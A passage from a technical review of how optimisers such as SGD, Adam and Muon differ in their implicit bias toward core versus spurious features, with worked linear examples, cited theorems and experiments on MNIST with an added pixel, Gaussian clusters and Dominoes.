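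With a single output, spectral descent becomes normalised gradient descent, with the Euclidean limit. The gradient $g$ is a single row whose only singular value is its length, so $UV^\top$ is $g/\|g\|_2$. The same is true with two outputs, because the two rows of a two-class cross-entropy gradient are always exact opposites and the matrix still has only one non-zero singular value. On a two-class task such as Waterbirds, this theory therefore gives SGD and Muon the same limit if they train only the last layer.

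### Three against five

Suppose every training example is

$$x = y\,(3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1)$$

so one input is three times as strong as each of the other five, and all six agree with the label. Every gradient is a multiple of $(3,1,1,1,1,1)$. From a start at zero, gradient descent moves along that vector, and sign descent moves along $(1,1,1,1,1,1)$. These are also the directions with the largest margins under the Euclidean norm and under Adam's norm, so in this example the two methods differ from the first step and more training doesn't change either answer.

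We test both classifiers on examples in which the spurious inputs have reversed. The table gives their scores when the strong input is the core feature and when it is the spurious one.

| Strong input | Test example with label 1 | Euclidean solution | Adam-type solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | (3, −1, −1, −1, −1, −1) | 9 − 5 = 4, right | 3 − 5 = −2, wrong |
| Spurious | (−3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | −9 + 5 = −4, wrong | −3 + 5 = 2, right |

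In the Euclidean solution, the strong input's size affects the prediction twice, through the input itself and through its weight. When a strong input of size $s$ is opposed by $k$ weak inputs of size 1, the Euclidean solution follows the strong input if $s^2$ is greater than $k$, while the Adam-type solution follows it if $s$ is greater than $k$. For $s=3$, the two disagree only when there are between four and eight weak inputs. With one or two, both classifiers follow the strong input, and with ten or more, both follow the weak ones. Which inputs a classifier follows therefore depends on the number of opposing weak inputs as well as on the strong input's size and the optimiser.

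That number depends on how the data are represented. The five weak inputs always move together, so a rotation could combine them into one input of size $\sqrt5\approx2.24$ without losing any information. The comparison is still 9 to 5 for the Euclidean solution, but it becomes 3 to 2.24 for the Adam-type solution, which now follows the strong input, so its results in both rows of the table are reversed.

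### Fitting the peculiarities of single examples

A weak feature can also be one that occurs in a single training example and never again. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, built a dataset from such features. More than half of its labels are 1, and the inputs are as follows:

- The first input equals the label and is the core feature.
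- The next two inputs are always 1.
- Each example also has a private block of five inputs, which are zero in all other examples. If the label is 1, one of the five is 1 and the rest are zero. If the label is −1, all five are 1.

The loss is the squared error, so training ends at finite weights. Let $X$ hold the examples as rows and $y$ the labels. Wilson and colleagues proved that if some multiple of $\mathrm{sign}(X^\top y)$ fits the labels exactly, Adam, RMSProp and an older adaptive method called AdaGrad all converge to that multiple when the weights start at zero. In this example, $\mathrm{sign}(X^\top y)$ gives the first three inputs a weight of $+1$ and each active private input a weight equal to its example's label. Scaled by a quarter, these weights produce an output of $\tfrac14(1+2+1)=1$ for a positive example and $\tfrac14(-1+2-5)=-1$ for a negative one, which match the labels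 exactly.

A new example's private inputs did not appear in training, so the classifier's output is only $\tfrac14(y+2)$, which is 0.75 for a positive example and 0.25 for a negative one. Both are above zero, so the classifier labels every example positive. Its error rate is therefore the share of negative examples, which can be arbitrarily close to half.

Gradient descent started from zero instead finds the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. With 60 positive and 40 negative training examples, that solution has a weight of about 0.97 on the core input, 0.013 on each constant input and at most 0.012 in absolute value on any private input. Its outputs on new examples are about 0.99 and −0.94, so it classifies them all correctly. The core input is strong here because it appears in all 100 examples, while each private input appears in only one. The construction therefore belongs with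 the first row of the table above. A dataset with a frequent spurious feature and rarer core features could favour the adaptive methods.

Regularisation can remove the difference in this linear case. Zou, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Generalization of Adam in Learning Neural Networks with Proper Regularization*, point out that adding a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2$ to a convex loss, however small $\lambda$ is, leaves only one minimum, so Adam and gradient descent reach the same classifier if training succeeds. In the three-against-five example, that minimum lies along $(3,1,1,1,1,1)$, so with the penalty Adam would give the same answers as the Euclidean classifier, whether right or wrong. The argument doesn't cover AdamW, which shrinks the weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the loss. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Xie and Li in which,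 if AdamW converges, its limit satisfies the optimality conditions of a problem with a bound on the largest weight.

Zou and colleagues argue that the gap survives regularisation in a neural network because the loss is no longer convex. They model each input as an image with two patches. One patch contains the core feature, a single entry equal to the label. The other contains random noise in $s$ entries and a faint copy of the core feature with the wrong sign. They train a two-layer convolutional network, which applies the same weights to both patches, to predict the label.

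Early in training, gradient descent favours the patch with the larger Euclidean norm, and Adam favours the one with more non-zero entries. Suppose the noise patch has 100 noisy entries with a standard deviation of 0.08. Its Euclidean norm is about 0.8, less than the core feature's 1, so gradient descent learns the core feature. But the noise entries' absolute values add up to about 6.4. Adam moves every weight by about the same amount, so its updates produce a much larger response to the noise than to the core feature. While fitting the noise patch, Adam also fits the wrong-signed copy of the core feature. The noise is different at test time, so having fitted it no longer helps, but the classifier still has the wrong sign for the core feature.

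Both methods reach zero training error in the theorem. The test error of gradient descent is close to zero, while Adam's is at least about one half. The result holds for weight decay with $0<\lambda<\lambda_0$, where $\lambda_0$ is of order

$$\frac{1}{d^{(q-1)/4}\,n\,\mathrm{polylog}(n)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ the number of entries in a patch, $q\ge3$ the power in the network's activation function $\max(0,z)^q$, and $\mathrm{polylog}(n)$ a power of $\log n$. Zou and colleagues say that a larger penalty would trap training at zero weights. Within the allowed range, weight decay has little effect until late in training. By then each network already relies on a patch, and it still relies on that patch at the minimum it reaches.

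Zou and colleagues acknowledge that this model is deliberately extreme. Every example contains the wrong-signed copy, and the core feature occupies one entry while the noise occupies many. If the core feature were spread thinly and the misleading one concentrated, the same early preference would help Adam. As visual evidence, Zou and colleagues show the first-layer filters of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, after training on CIFAR-10. The filters trained with Adam look noisier than those trained with SGD, but noisy filters alone don't show how much a network relies on noise.

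### When the largest margin favours the shortcut

Gradient descent can also prefer a spurious feature when the core feature predicts every label perfectly. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trace this to the margin itself. Their inputs are

$$x = (Bz,\; y,\; \delta)$$

where $y$ is the label and also the core input, $z$ is a spurious feature (a "shortcut") that equals the label in 90% of training examples, $B$ makes the shortcut larger, and $\delta$ is random noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with $B=10$ and 300 inputs in total. At test, the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. The model classified all the training examples correctly but scored below 40% on the test set. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of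 those where it didn't. Accuracy was still below chance after 50,000 passes through the training data, by which point the training loss was around $10^{-9}$, so stopping too early doesn't explain the failure.

The classifier relies on the shortcut because the shortcut needs less weight than the core input. A weight of 1 on the core input gives every example a score of 1, with a squared norm of 1. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives most examples the same score, with a squared norm of only 0.01, but the exceptions score −1. The classifier can correct them by memorising their noise. With ten exceptions and 1,000 noise inputs, raising each exception's score by 2 adds only about 0.04 to the squared norm. The memorised noise disturbs the other scores a little, so the actual weights must be somewhat larger, but the squared norm stays far below 1. Minimising the Euclidean norm therefore leads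 to a classifier that uses the shortcut for most examples and memorised noise for the rest.

Puli and colleagues proved that this happens with high probability if exceptions make up less than a tenth of the training data, there are enough noise inputs relative to the number of exceptions, and $B$ is large enough. It can happen even with fewer weights than training examples. The theorem is about the Euclidean margin, so it doesn't establish whether Adam would do better on the same data.

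Puli and colleagues propose replacing the preference for a large minimum score with a preference for equal scores. Their method, margin control (MARG-CTRL), uses losses that fall as an example's score rises to a threshold and increase beyond it. In their linear task, if there are fewer inputs than examples, a classifier that gives every training example the same positive score must use only the core input. They report that margin control matched or beat two-stage methods that need more computation on several vision and language tasks, without labels for the shortcut in the training data. The method depends on the training set containing exceptions to the shortcut. The three-against-five data has none, and both classifiers already give every example the same score.

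### How close training comes to the limit

Theorems about the limit help predict the trained model only if training gets near that limit, and gradient descent approaches its limit very slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that for almost every dataset the distance in direction from the limit shrinks like $1/\log t$, so halving it requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Zhang and colleagues' bound for Adam shrinks much faster, as $t^{-1/4}$ when the learning rate falls as $1/\sqrt t$. After equally long training, Adam may therefore be near its limit while SGD is still far from its own, in which case comparing the two limits won't predict how the trained models differ.

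Adam's limit also depends on $\epsilon$. As the loss falls, the gradients shrink until even a small $\epsilon$ outweighs them, and Adam then behaves like gradient descent with momentum. *The Implicit Bias for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2020) uses this to derive a Euclidean limit for Adam. Zhang and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to zero because people seldom train long enough to reach that stage with the usual value of $10^{-8}$. The two theorems are compatible because the Euclidean limit describes the eventual end of training, while Zhang and colleagues' result describes a long period before it. In simulations by Fan and colleagues, Adam first approached the largest margin under its own norm and later drifted towards the Euclidean one.

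The drift takes far longer than the change in the updates, according to Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*. If the learning rate falls as $t^{-a}$ with $\tfrac13<a<1$, the updates become proportional to the gradient after

$$\Theta\!\left((\log(1/\epsilon))^{1/(1-a)}\right)$$

steps, where $\Theta$ means "up to constant factors". For $a=\tfrac12$ this is the square of $\log(1/\epsilon)$. But reaching a given Euclidean margin, between the best that Adam's own limit can offer and the true maximum, takes a number of steps that grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$. By the time the updates change, the weights have already grown to a size of order $\log(1/\epsilon)$, and turning such a long vector requires a movement of similar length. Gradient descent on a nearly fitted dataset supplies that movement only slowly.

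Fan and Szepesvári tested this on eight artificial datasets. At the smallest $\epsilon$ they tried, $10^{-11}$, Adam's update was within about 6% of a plain gradient step at the end of the transition, yet about 83% of the gap in Euclidean margin remained. Adam can therefore behave like SGD at each step while the classifier still reflects Adam's earlier behaviour. In the three-against-five example, Adam would go from wrong test answers to right ones if the strong feature is core, and the reverse if it is spurious. Larger values of $\epsilon$, which experimenters sometimes choose when tuning Adam, make this change happen earlier.

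Small batches can also change the limit. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) gives datasets on which Adam, using one example per step, provably reaches the Euclidean solution instead of the one predicted by full-batch theory. On other datasets it still reaches the full-batch solution. Signum, which takes the sign of the momentum, has the same limit at every batch size, so the difference comes from how Adam averages squared gradients that vary between examples.

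## Handwritten digits with an added pixel

In the linear theory, gradient descent favours the stronger of two features, whether it is core or spurious. Dragutinović and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a small image classifier, using a spurious feature whose strength they could adjust without changing how well it predicts the label.

In this version of MNIST, every training image of a handwritten digit has one added pixel lit up. The pixel's position depends on the digit, so every 3 has it in one place and every 4 has it in another. The shape of the digit is the core feature and the pixel is the spurious one. Either is enough to classify every training image correctly. Unlike Waterbirds, this training set has no images that break the spurious correlation.

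### The test sets and the training

Dragutinović and colleagues tested each network in four ways:

| Test set | Image | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Test | A digit with its usual pixel | The digit, which the pixel also indicates |
| Digit-only | A digit without an added pixel | The digit |
| Misaligned, label = digit | A digit with the pixel of the digit below it | The digit |
| Misaligned, label = pixel | The same images as in the row above | The digit that the pixel indicates |

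In the misaligned images, a 7 has the pixel that was paired with 6 in training, and a 0 has the one paired with 9. The digit-only set is the ordinary MNIST test set.

The network has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels, and a pooling step between them that shrinks the image. Two fully connected layers follow, with 128 and 10 outputs. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, so the network needs its later layers to map a pixel's position to a digit. All the weights start as random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.01, consistent with the small starting weights in the linear theory. The loss is cross-entropy.

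Training lasted ten passes through the data in batches of 64, or about 9,400 steps, with a test every 100 steps. SGD and Muon used a momentum of 0.95, and Adam used its usual constants. Dragutinović and colleagues tried several learning rates for each optimiser and kept the best. They used Keller Jordan's implementation of Muon, which trains some of the network's parameters with Adam, and set the learning rate for the parameters trained by Muon to 80 times the rate for the others.

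### Which feature each network used

With SGD, accuracy on the test and digit-only sets rose together and separated only when digit-only accuracy peaked. Until then, removing the pixel made almost no difference, so the network was classifying by shape. With Muon, the two accuracies separated earlier, and the network was already relying partly on the pixel by the time digit-only accuracy peaked.

Digit-only accuracy peaked higher with SGD than with Muon or Adam. It then fell for all three optimisers because the networks came to rely more on the pixel.

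The networks differed more on the misaligned images. At the end of training, the SGD network classified these images by the digit more often than by the pixel, while the Muon network did the opposite. Dragutinović and colleagues also plotted the average probability that each network assigned to the two answers, in case counting only the top answer had exaggerated the difference, and found the same pattern. They show these results as curves and state no accuracies in the text, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps.

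A single counterexample refutes the claim that SGD always does worse than Adam or Muon when there is a spurious feature. Dragutinović and colleagues attribute this view to several earlier studies, including one in which Vasudeva and colleagues found Adam more resistant to simplicity bias. They also attribute it to *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020), but this is less convincing. Shah and colleagues found extreme reliance on the simplest feature with "SGD and variants", and checked that it held across optimisers. They argue that standard training has this bias in general, which the pixel experiment doesn't contradict.

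### From learned strength to observed reliance

Dragutinović and colleagues compare these curves with the linear theory. They had no way to read a feature's learned strength from a real network. What they could observe was how often the network followed each feature on the misaligned images, which they call the feature's presence. They therefore assumed strength curves shaped like those of the linear network, $s_1(t)$ and $s_2(t)$, and converted them into presence with the formula

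$$p_i(t) = s_i(t)\,\min\left(\frac{1}{\max_t s_i(t)},\; \frac{1}{s_1(t)+s_2(t)}\right)$$

The first term in the minimum divides a feature's strength by the highest value it reaches, which keeps its presence at or below 1. The second term represents competition by keeping the sum of the two presences at or below 1, just as the two accuracies on the misaligned images can't add up to more than 100%. Once both features are strong, each one's presence is its share of the total strength.

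The linear network's learning curves illustrate the formula's effect. In a hypothetical example, the digit has a final strength of 4 and the pixel 1 under gradient flow, while under spectral descent the digit has a final strength of 1 and the pixel 4.

| Method | Time | Strength of digit and pixel | Presence of digit and pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 1.04 | 2.00 and 0.008 | 50% and 0.4% |
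| Gradient flow | 1.61 | 3.96 and 0.024 | 99% and 0.6% |
| Gradient flow | 3.45 | 4.00 and 0.50 | 89% and 11% |
| Gradient flow | end | 4 and 1 | 80% and 20% |
| Spectral descent | 0.71 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 50% and 12.5% |
| Spectral descent | 1.00 | 1 and 1 | 50% and 25% |
| Spectral descent | 1.41 | 1 and 2 | 33% and 50% |
| Spectral descent | 2.00 | 1 and 4 | 20% and 80% |

These numbers follow the same general pattern as the experimental results. Under gradient flow, the digit becomes almost completely dominant before the pixel takes a modest share. Under spectral descent, the digit levels off at a lower value and the pixel then overtakes it. Dragutinović and colleagues found a "striking qualitative similarity" between their own assumed curves and the measured ones, and concluded that the linear theory is a good mental model of feature learning under both optimisers.

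That conclusion is better supported for the order of learning than for the outcome. In the table, the pixel wins under spectral descent only because its assumed final strength is larger than the digit's. If the digit's final strength were 4 and the pixel's 1 under both methods, both would end with the digit at 80% and the pixel at 20%. The formula always ranks the features by their final strengths, so any curves that end with the pixel ahead must rest on the same assumption. But in the linear network with uncorrelated features, gradient flow and spectral descent reach the same final strengths. The experiment therefore found a reversal under Muon that the linear theory did not predict.

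Learning at equal speeds doesn't obviously explain the reversal either. In the earlier example of two inputs that carry the same information, sign descent narrowed the stronger input's lead but did not reverse it. One possible explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that the pixel is identical in every image of a class, whereas handwriting varies. An untidy 4 may look like a 9, and further training can raise the network's score on that image by making it rely more on the pixel.

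### The effect of brightness

The pixel in these runs had an intensity of 1, the same as the brightest ink on the usual scale. Dragutinović and colleagues then trained networks on images with brighter pixels and recorded each optimiser's peak digit-only accuracy. SGD did better with fainter pixels, but Muon overtook it at an intensity of about 3.5, according to an earlier version of the paper. Beyond that point SGD's accuracy fell severely, while Muon's hardly changed.

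The pixel's brightness affects the strength of the spurious feature but not its correlation with the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls these two properties availability and predictivity. In its experiments on vectors and images, deep networks relied on available features more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and in its theory availability can outweigh predictivity. In the pixel experiment, both features predict the label perfectly, so they differ mainly in availability.

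The linear theory gives a reason for the crossover. A brighter pixel speeds up the early growth of its weights under gradient flow but not under spectral descent. Once the pixel is the stronger feature, SGD learns it first and then has little error left to learn the digits from. Under spectral descent, a brighter pixel still increases the effect of a given weight on the output, so the theory allows for some decline under Muon, but a much gentler one.

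At the crossover, the added pixel is still much smaller than the digit. With the usual scaling, the squared pixel values of an MNIST digit add up to about 88 on average, while a single pixel of intensity 3.5 contributes about 12, or a seventh of that. Much of the ink is common to several digits and so helps little in predicting the label, which may be why such a small input can compete. The value of 3.5 is therefore specific to this dataset and network, but the direction of the effect carries over, since strengthening the spurious feature turned SGD from the better choice into the worse one.

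The same sweep shows that SGD is not always the safer optimiser either when features are spurious. Someone choosing an optimiser would need to know whether the spurious feature in their data is weaker or stronger than the core one. In MNIST the experimenter sets this relative strength with one number, but in photographs it is hard to measure and may differ between spurious features.

### Longer training, linear probes and missing pixels

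Dragutinović and colleagues extended training to 100 passes to test whether SGD's preference for the digit would give way to the pixel after a long plateau. SGD's accuracies on the misaligned images levelled off, and the researchers doubt that more training would change the result.

This is good evidence about any realistic length of training, but weaker about where the weights would eventually converge. If they approach their final direction as slowly as in Soudry and colleagues' result for linear classifiers, extending training from 9,400 steps to 94,000 would remove only about a fifth of the remaining distance.

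Dragutinović and colleagues also checked whether the networks lost information about the digits as they came to rely on the pixel. They fitted a linear probe, a simple linear classifier, to the output of the last hidden layer at different points in training. For both SGD and Muon, probes could identify both the digit and the pixel perfectly on the misaligned images. Digit accuracy therefore fell because the network gave more weight to the pixel, not because it lost information about the digit's shape. Decoded accuracy was about equally high for the two optimisers, although reliance on the pixel differed, so retraining the last layer on suitable images could probably repair either network.

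The probes are less informative about *when* each network learned the pixel. A bright spot at a fixed position is easy to recover even from layers with nearly random weights, so a successful probe doesn't show that training had built a detector for it. This matters for the claim that SGD learns the features one at a time, because the evidence for it, the late separation of the test and digit-only curves, is about the network's use of the features rather than when it learned them.

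In the last check, only 95% or 90% of the training images had the pixel. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026; NTK is the neural tangent kernel, a tool for analysing how networks train) reports that a spurious feature becomes more available as its correlation with the label rises, so leaving the pixel out of some images should weaken the feature. Doing so almost entirely removed the original difference between the optimisers, and all three reached nearly perfect peak accuracy on the digit-only set.

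Dragutinović and colleagues therefore compared peak accuracy on the misaligned images, with the digit as the correct label. SGD again did better than Muon and Adam when the pixels were faint, and bright pixels again hurt it more. The crossover therefore also occurs when the correlation is imperfect. In this case, however, the optimisers differed noticeably only on images where the pixel contradicts the digit, so all three would perform about equally well if the pixel were missing at deployment.

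This check also leaves out a common kind of spurious correlation, in which the feature sometimes indicates the wrong label. The remaining 5% or 10% of the training images had no added pixel, so the pixel never indicated the wrong digit. Waterbirds and CelebA do include training images with a misleading feature, and a network that relies on that feature makes errors on them that training can correct.

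### Stopping time, learning rates and weight decay

Peak accuracy on the digit-only set is a form of oracle selection, because picking the best of about 94 versions of each network, one for each test at 100-step intervals, requires images without the spurious pixel. Accuracy on images with the pixel can't be used to find the peak, since it stays high while digit-only accuracy falls. The earlier version of the paper suggests that SGD might be the better choice with early stopping, but stopping at the right time would require already knowing about the pixel.

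The evidence favouring SGD with a faint pixel doesn't depend entirely on reporting peak results, because the SGD network still preferred the digit at the end of training and the Muon network did not. The brightness sweep includes only peak results, so the crossover could come at a different brightness for networks trained to the end. Sampling error is a smaller concern than on CelebA, because with MNIST's 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 95% has a standard error of about 0.2 points.

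The choice of learning rates is harder to assess because Dragutinović and colleagues kept the "best performing" rate for each optimiser without saying which accuracy they used. If they used digit-only accuracy, the selection drew on test-distribution data a second time. If they used ordinary test accuracy, many rates may have scored close to 100%, and the choice among them could have been nearly arbitrary, even though those rates might lead to different reliance on the pixel. *Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization* found, in a systematically tuned comparison on a much simpler problem, that several advantages others had reported for Muon were sensitive to such settings. A reported disadvantage could be as well.

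Muon's parameters had a weight decay of 0.1, although the default in Jordan's code is zero. The description of the experiment lists none for SGD or Adam, so the comparison seems to have changed both the update rule and the penalty on large weights.

The weight decay is unlikely to explain why Muon began using the pixel early. For each unit of learning rate, Muon's step has singular values of about 1, while the decay, if it works as in AdamW, removes a tenth of each singular value of the weight matrix. The decay therefore has little effect while the weights are small, and balances the step only when a singular value approaches 10. It could matter more for the Muon network's final preference for the pixel. A limit on the weights favours features that raise the lowest scores with small weights, and a pixel that looks the same in every image of a class may be such a feature. Training Muon without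 decay, or SGD and Adam with it, would show how much of the final difference comes from the update rule, and each run takes only minutes on a single graphics processor.

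## Synthetic tasks on which Adam learns more complex features than SGD

Vasudeva and colleagues compared features of different complexity, whereas brightening a pixel strengthens a spurious feature without making it harder or easier to compute. In most of their tasks, the simple feature depends on a single input or a straight boundary, while the complex one requires a non-linear combination of inputs. They argue that networks trained with SGD tend to rely on the simple feature alone, while those trained with Adam also learn the complex one. Their evidence comes from theorems about a small network and experiments on several datasets, most of them artificial.

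### Three clusters and a bent boundary

The theorems concern points with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The negative examples form one round Gaussian cluster centred at $(-\mu_3, 0)$. The positive examples form two, centred at $(\mu_1, \mu)$ and $(\mu_1, -\mu)$, where

$$\mu_1 = \frac{\mu}{2}\left(\omega - \frac1\omega\right), \qquad \mu_3 = \frac{\mu}{2}\left(\omega + \frac1\omega\right)$$

$\mu$ sets the scale of the layout, $\omega$ sets its shape, and every cluster has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each direction. With $\mu=0.3$ and $\omega=2$, the negative centre is at (−0.375, 0) and the positive centres are at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3).

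The first input separates the classes fairly well by itself. The second has no linear relation to the label, since positive examples lie above the axis as often as below it, but a point far from the axis in either direction is probably positive.

The best boundary is therefore bent. It is a smooth curve through the origin, and as the clusters get narrower it approaches the two straight arms of

$$\omega x_1 + |x_2| = 0$$

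The point (−0.05, 0.3) is 0.275 from the upper positive centre and about 0.44 from the negative centre, so the best guess is that it is positive. But a straight boundary at $x_1=0$ classifies it as negative.

Vasudeva and colleagues adapted this layout from the "slabs" of Shah and colleagues, who measured a feature's complexity by how many linear pieces a classifier needs if it uses only that feature. Gaussian clusters are somewhat more realistic than slabs and make the gradient easier to calculate.

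The network has one trained layer and computes

$$f(x) = \sum_j a_j \max(0,\, w_j\cdot x)$$

The function $\max(0,z)$ is called a ReLU, and a neuron is active on an example when $w_j\cdot x$ is positive. Each output weight $a_j$ is fixed at 1 or −1, so training changes only the $w_j$. The loss is linear, meaning the average of $-y f(x)$, and the gradient is the population gradient, an average over infinitely many examples. The descent direction for one neuron is then

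$$-\nabla_{w_j} L = a_j\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(w_j\cdot x \ge 0)\; y\,x\big]$$

No other neuron's weights appear in this formula, so we can follow the neurons one at a time.

Margin theory would not have distinguished the two optimisers here. Vasudeva and colleagues point out that, in a separable version of the data, classifiers with straight and bent decision boundaries both satisfy the optimality conditions for maximising the Euclidean margin and the margin based on the largest weight. They therefore had to analyse the path of training as well as its possible end points.

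### One neuron under two update rules

A neuron is positive if $a_j=1$. The positive clusters pull a positive neuron towards their centres, and the negative cluster pushes it away from the negative centre, which also moves it to the right along the first axis. Each cluster's influence depends on how much of the cluster activates the neuron.

Suppose $\mu=0.3$, $\omega=2$ and $\sigma=0.2$, and the neuron points 45 degrees above the first axis. It is active on about 97% of the upper positive cluster, 40% of the lower one and 9% of the negative one. Their contributions add up to a pull that points only 26 degrees above the axis. Gradient flow follows this pull, so the neuron turns downwards. By the time the neuron reaches 26 degrees, the pull points only about 15 degrees above the axis, and the neuron keeps turning until it lies along the axis.

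A neuron that starts below the axis turns upwards in the same way. Negative neurons end up pointing along $(-1,0)$. The trained network is then a positive multiple of $\max(0,x_1)$ minus a positive multiple of $\max(0,-x_1)$, so it classifies by the sign of $x_1$. Gradient flow has learned the straight boundary, and the network ignores the second input.

Sign descent uses only the signs of the pull's two components. A pull at 26 degrees has two positive components, so the step is (1, 1), and a neuron at 45 degrees stays at that angle. Positive neurons that start below the axis move along (1, −1). The vertical part of each step carries a negative neuron across the axis and the next step carries it back, so on average it moves along (−1, 0).

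In a wide network, about a quarter of the neurons end up on each diagonal and half point along (−1, 0). The output is then proportional to

$$\tfrac14\max(0,x_1+x_2) + \tfrac14\max(0,x_1-x_2) - \tfrac12\max(0,-x_1)$$

Where $x_1<0$ and $|x_1|<|x_2|$, this equals $\tfrac14(3x_1+|x_2|)$, so the boundary is $3x_1+|x_2|=0$. For $\omega=2$, the best boundary is close to $2x_1+|x_2|=0$, so sign descent bends the boundary in the right direction but not quite far enough.

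This success depends on how the clusters lie relative to the input axes. Rotating the data by 45 degrees leaves the problem just as hard, and gradient flow's solution simply rotates with the data. With the numbers above, the pull on every positive neuron lies within about 28 degrees of the old first axis, which is now the diagonal (1, 1). Both components of the pull are therefore positive, so every sign descent step moves these neurons exactly along the diagonal. Sign descent then learns the same straight boundary as gradient flow. As in the linear examples, its advantage on a weak feature depends on that feature having its own input.

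### The range of the theorems and the size of the gain

The formal result for gradient flow assumes $\omega\ge2$ and $\mu/\sigma\ge0.8$. The result for sign descent assumes small starting weights, $\omega\ge2$ and $\mu/\sigma$ between 0.8 and 1.5. The range of $\mu/\sigma$ for gradient flow appears to be too wide. With $\omega=2$ and $\mu/\sigma=10$, a neuron at 45 degrees is active on only about 4% of the lower positive cluster, and according to the formula, it turns away from the axis, towards the upper cluster.

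Vasudeva and colleagues find the same behaviour in a separate analysis of clusters that have shrunk to points. With $\omega=2$, their formulas give about 30% of the positive neurons off the axis under gradient descent, compared with 59% under sign descent. Gradient descent's boundary is therefore slightly bent too, and the contrast is weaker than for wider clusters. For Adam with $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ equal and close to 1, the share is again 59%, although half of those neurons point in slightly different directions, so long averaging doesn't remove the effect, at least in this case.

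A third theorem shows that the boundary $3x_1+|x_2|=0$ has a lower test error than $x_1=0$. For round clusters it requires $\mu/\sigma\ge0.8\,\omega$, which is at least 1.6, so no round-cluster dataset meets the conditions of both this theorem and the sign-descent theorem. This gap seems to come from the proofs rather than the networks, since at $\omega=2$ and $\mu/\sigma=1.5$, just inside the sign-descent range, the straight boundary misclassifies about 8% of points and the bent one just under 6%.

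In the simulations, Adam's test accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points higher than gradient descent's, because the clusters were so far apart that the straight boundary left little room for improvement. In one run with the population gradient and $\mu/\sigma=3$, the straight boundary misclassifies only about 0.6% of points and Adam gained 0.55 points, so it removed nearly all of the avoidable error. In another setting, moving the clusters closer together widened the gap from 0.32 points at $\mu=0.3$ to 0.595 at $\mu=0.25$.

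Several of these simulations also drop assumptions that the proofs need. The two optimisers still learned clearly different boundaries when trained on 5,000 examples with cross-entropy instead of the linear loss. Cross-entropy could have made gradient descent's boundary nonlinear too, because it gives more weight to misclassified examples, whereas the linear loss weights all examples equally. The difference also remained when up to 98 uninformative inputs were added.

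With batches of 50 examples, Adam's boundary was less bent than with full batches, though still more bent than SGD's. This fits the earlier finding that Adam can approach the Euclidean limit instead of its own when trained on one example at a time. Since nearly all practical training uses small batches, the full-batch theorems probably overstate the difference between Adam and SGD in practice.

Both inputs remain informative at test time, so the clusters contain no spurious feature. The theorems show only that gradient flow can ignore a useful non-linear feature. The other tasks address whether the same preference increases reliance on a spurious feature.

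### Digits with a coloured patch

Vasudeva and colleagues shrank MNIST images to 14 × 14 pixels and put a 2 × 2 coloured patch in the top left corner. They trained the network to distinguish zeros, which all had a red patch, from ones and twos, which all had a green patch. In the test images they swapped the colours, so the patch always indicated the wrong class.

The network had one hidden layer of 64 neurons. Training with each optimiser stopped when the loss reached 0.005, so both trained networks fitted the training data equally well.

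| Optimiser | Accuracy with swapped patches | Agreement with a linear model |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 66.6% | 95.5% |
| Adam | 86% | 84% |

The task has only two possible answers, so a network that misclassifies an image gives the answer the patch indicates. The network trained with SGD did this on about a third of the images, and the one trained with Adam on about a seventh. Both networks therefore classified by the digit more often than by the patch, although either feature was enough to fit the training set.

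The agreement figures measure how often each network gave the same answer as a linear classifier that Vasudeva and colleagues trained on the same task. High agreement doesn't by itself imply reliance on the patch, because a linear classifier can also use the shape of a digit. But the two networks' accuracies and agreement figures together nearly determine the linear classifier's accuracy. When two classifiers disagree on a two-class task, exactly one is right, so their accuracies can differ by no more than the share of images on which they disagree. SGD's network disagreed with the linear classifier on 4.5% of images, so the linear classifier's accuracy was at most about 71%. Adam's network disagreed with it on 16%, so its accuracy was at least about 70%.

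Adam's network was therefore right on almost every image where its prediction differed from the linear model's. Its more complex boundary captured the digits better, rather than just fitting the training data more irregularly. SGD's network did slightly worse than the linear model, despite having a hidden layer.

Dragutinović and colleagues found that the better optimiser depended on the brightness of their spurious pixel, so a patch of a different size or brightness might also change which optimiser does better.

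### Dominoes and the difference between learning and using

In Dominoes, the vehicle is the core feature and the handwritten digit above it is the spurious one. Shah and colleagues tested four network architectures on the original version, where the digit also predicts every label, and found that none responded to the vehicle. Shuffling the vehicle halves between images left the distribution of the networks' outputs essentially unchanged. The vehicles were learnable, since GoogLeNet, one of the four architectures, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

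Vasudeva and colleagues made the digit match the label in 95% or 99% of training images. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, from random weights for up to 500 passes through the training data. The table gives worst-group accuracies, averaged over five runs.

| Digit matches label | Measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Original images | 0.81% | 14.17% |
| 95% | Core-only (digit blacked out) | 1.66% | 20.63% |
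| 95% | Decoded (last layer retrained) | 71.04% | 84.66% |
| 99% | Original images | 0.00% | 0.20% |
| 99% | Core-only (digit blacked out) | 0.00% | 0.41% |
| 99% | Decoded (last layer retrained) | 60.42% | 71.37% |

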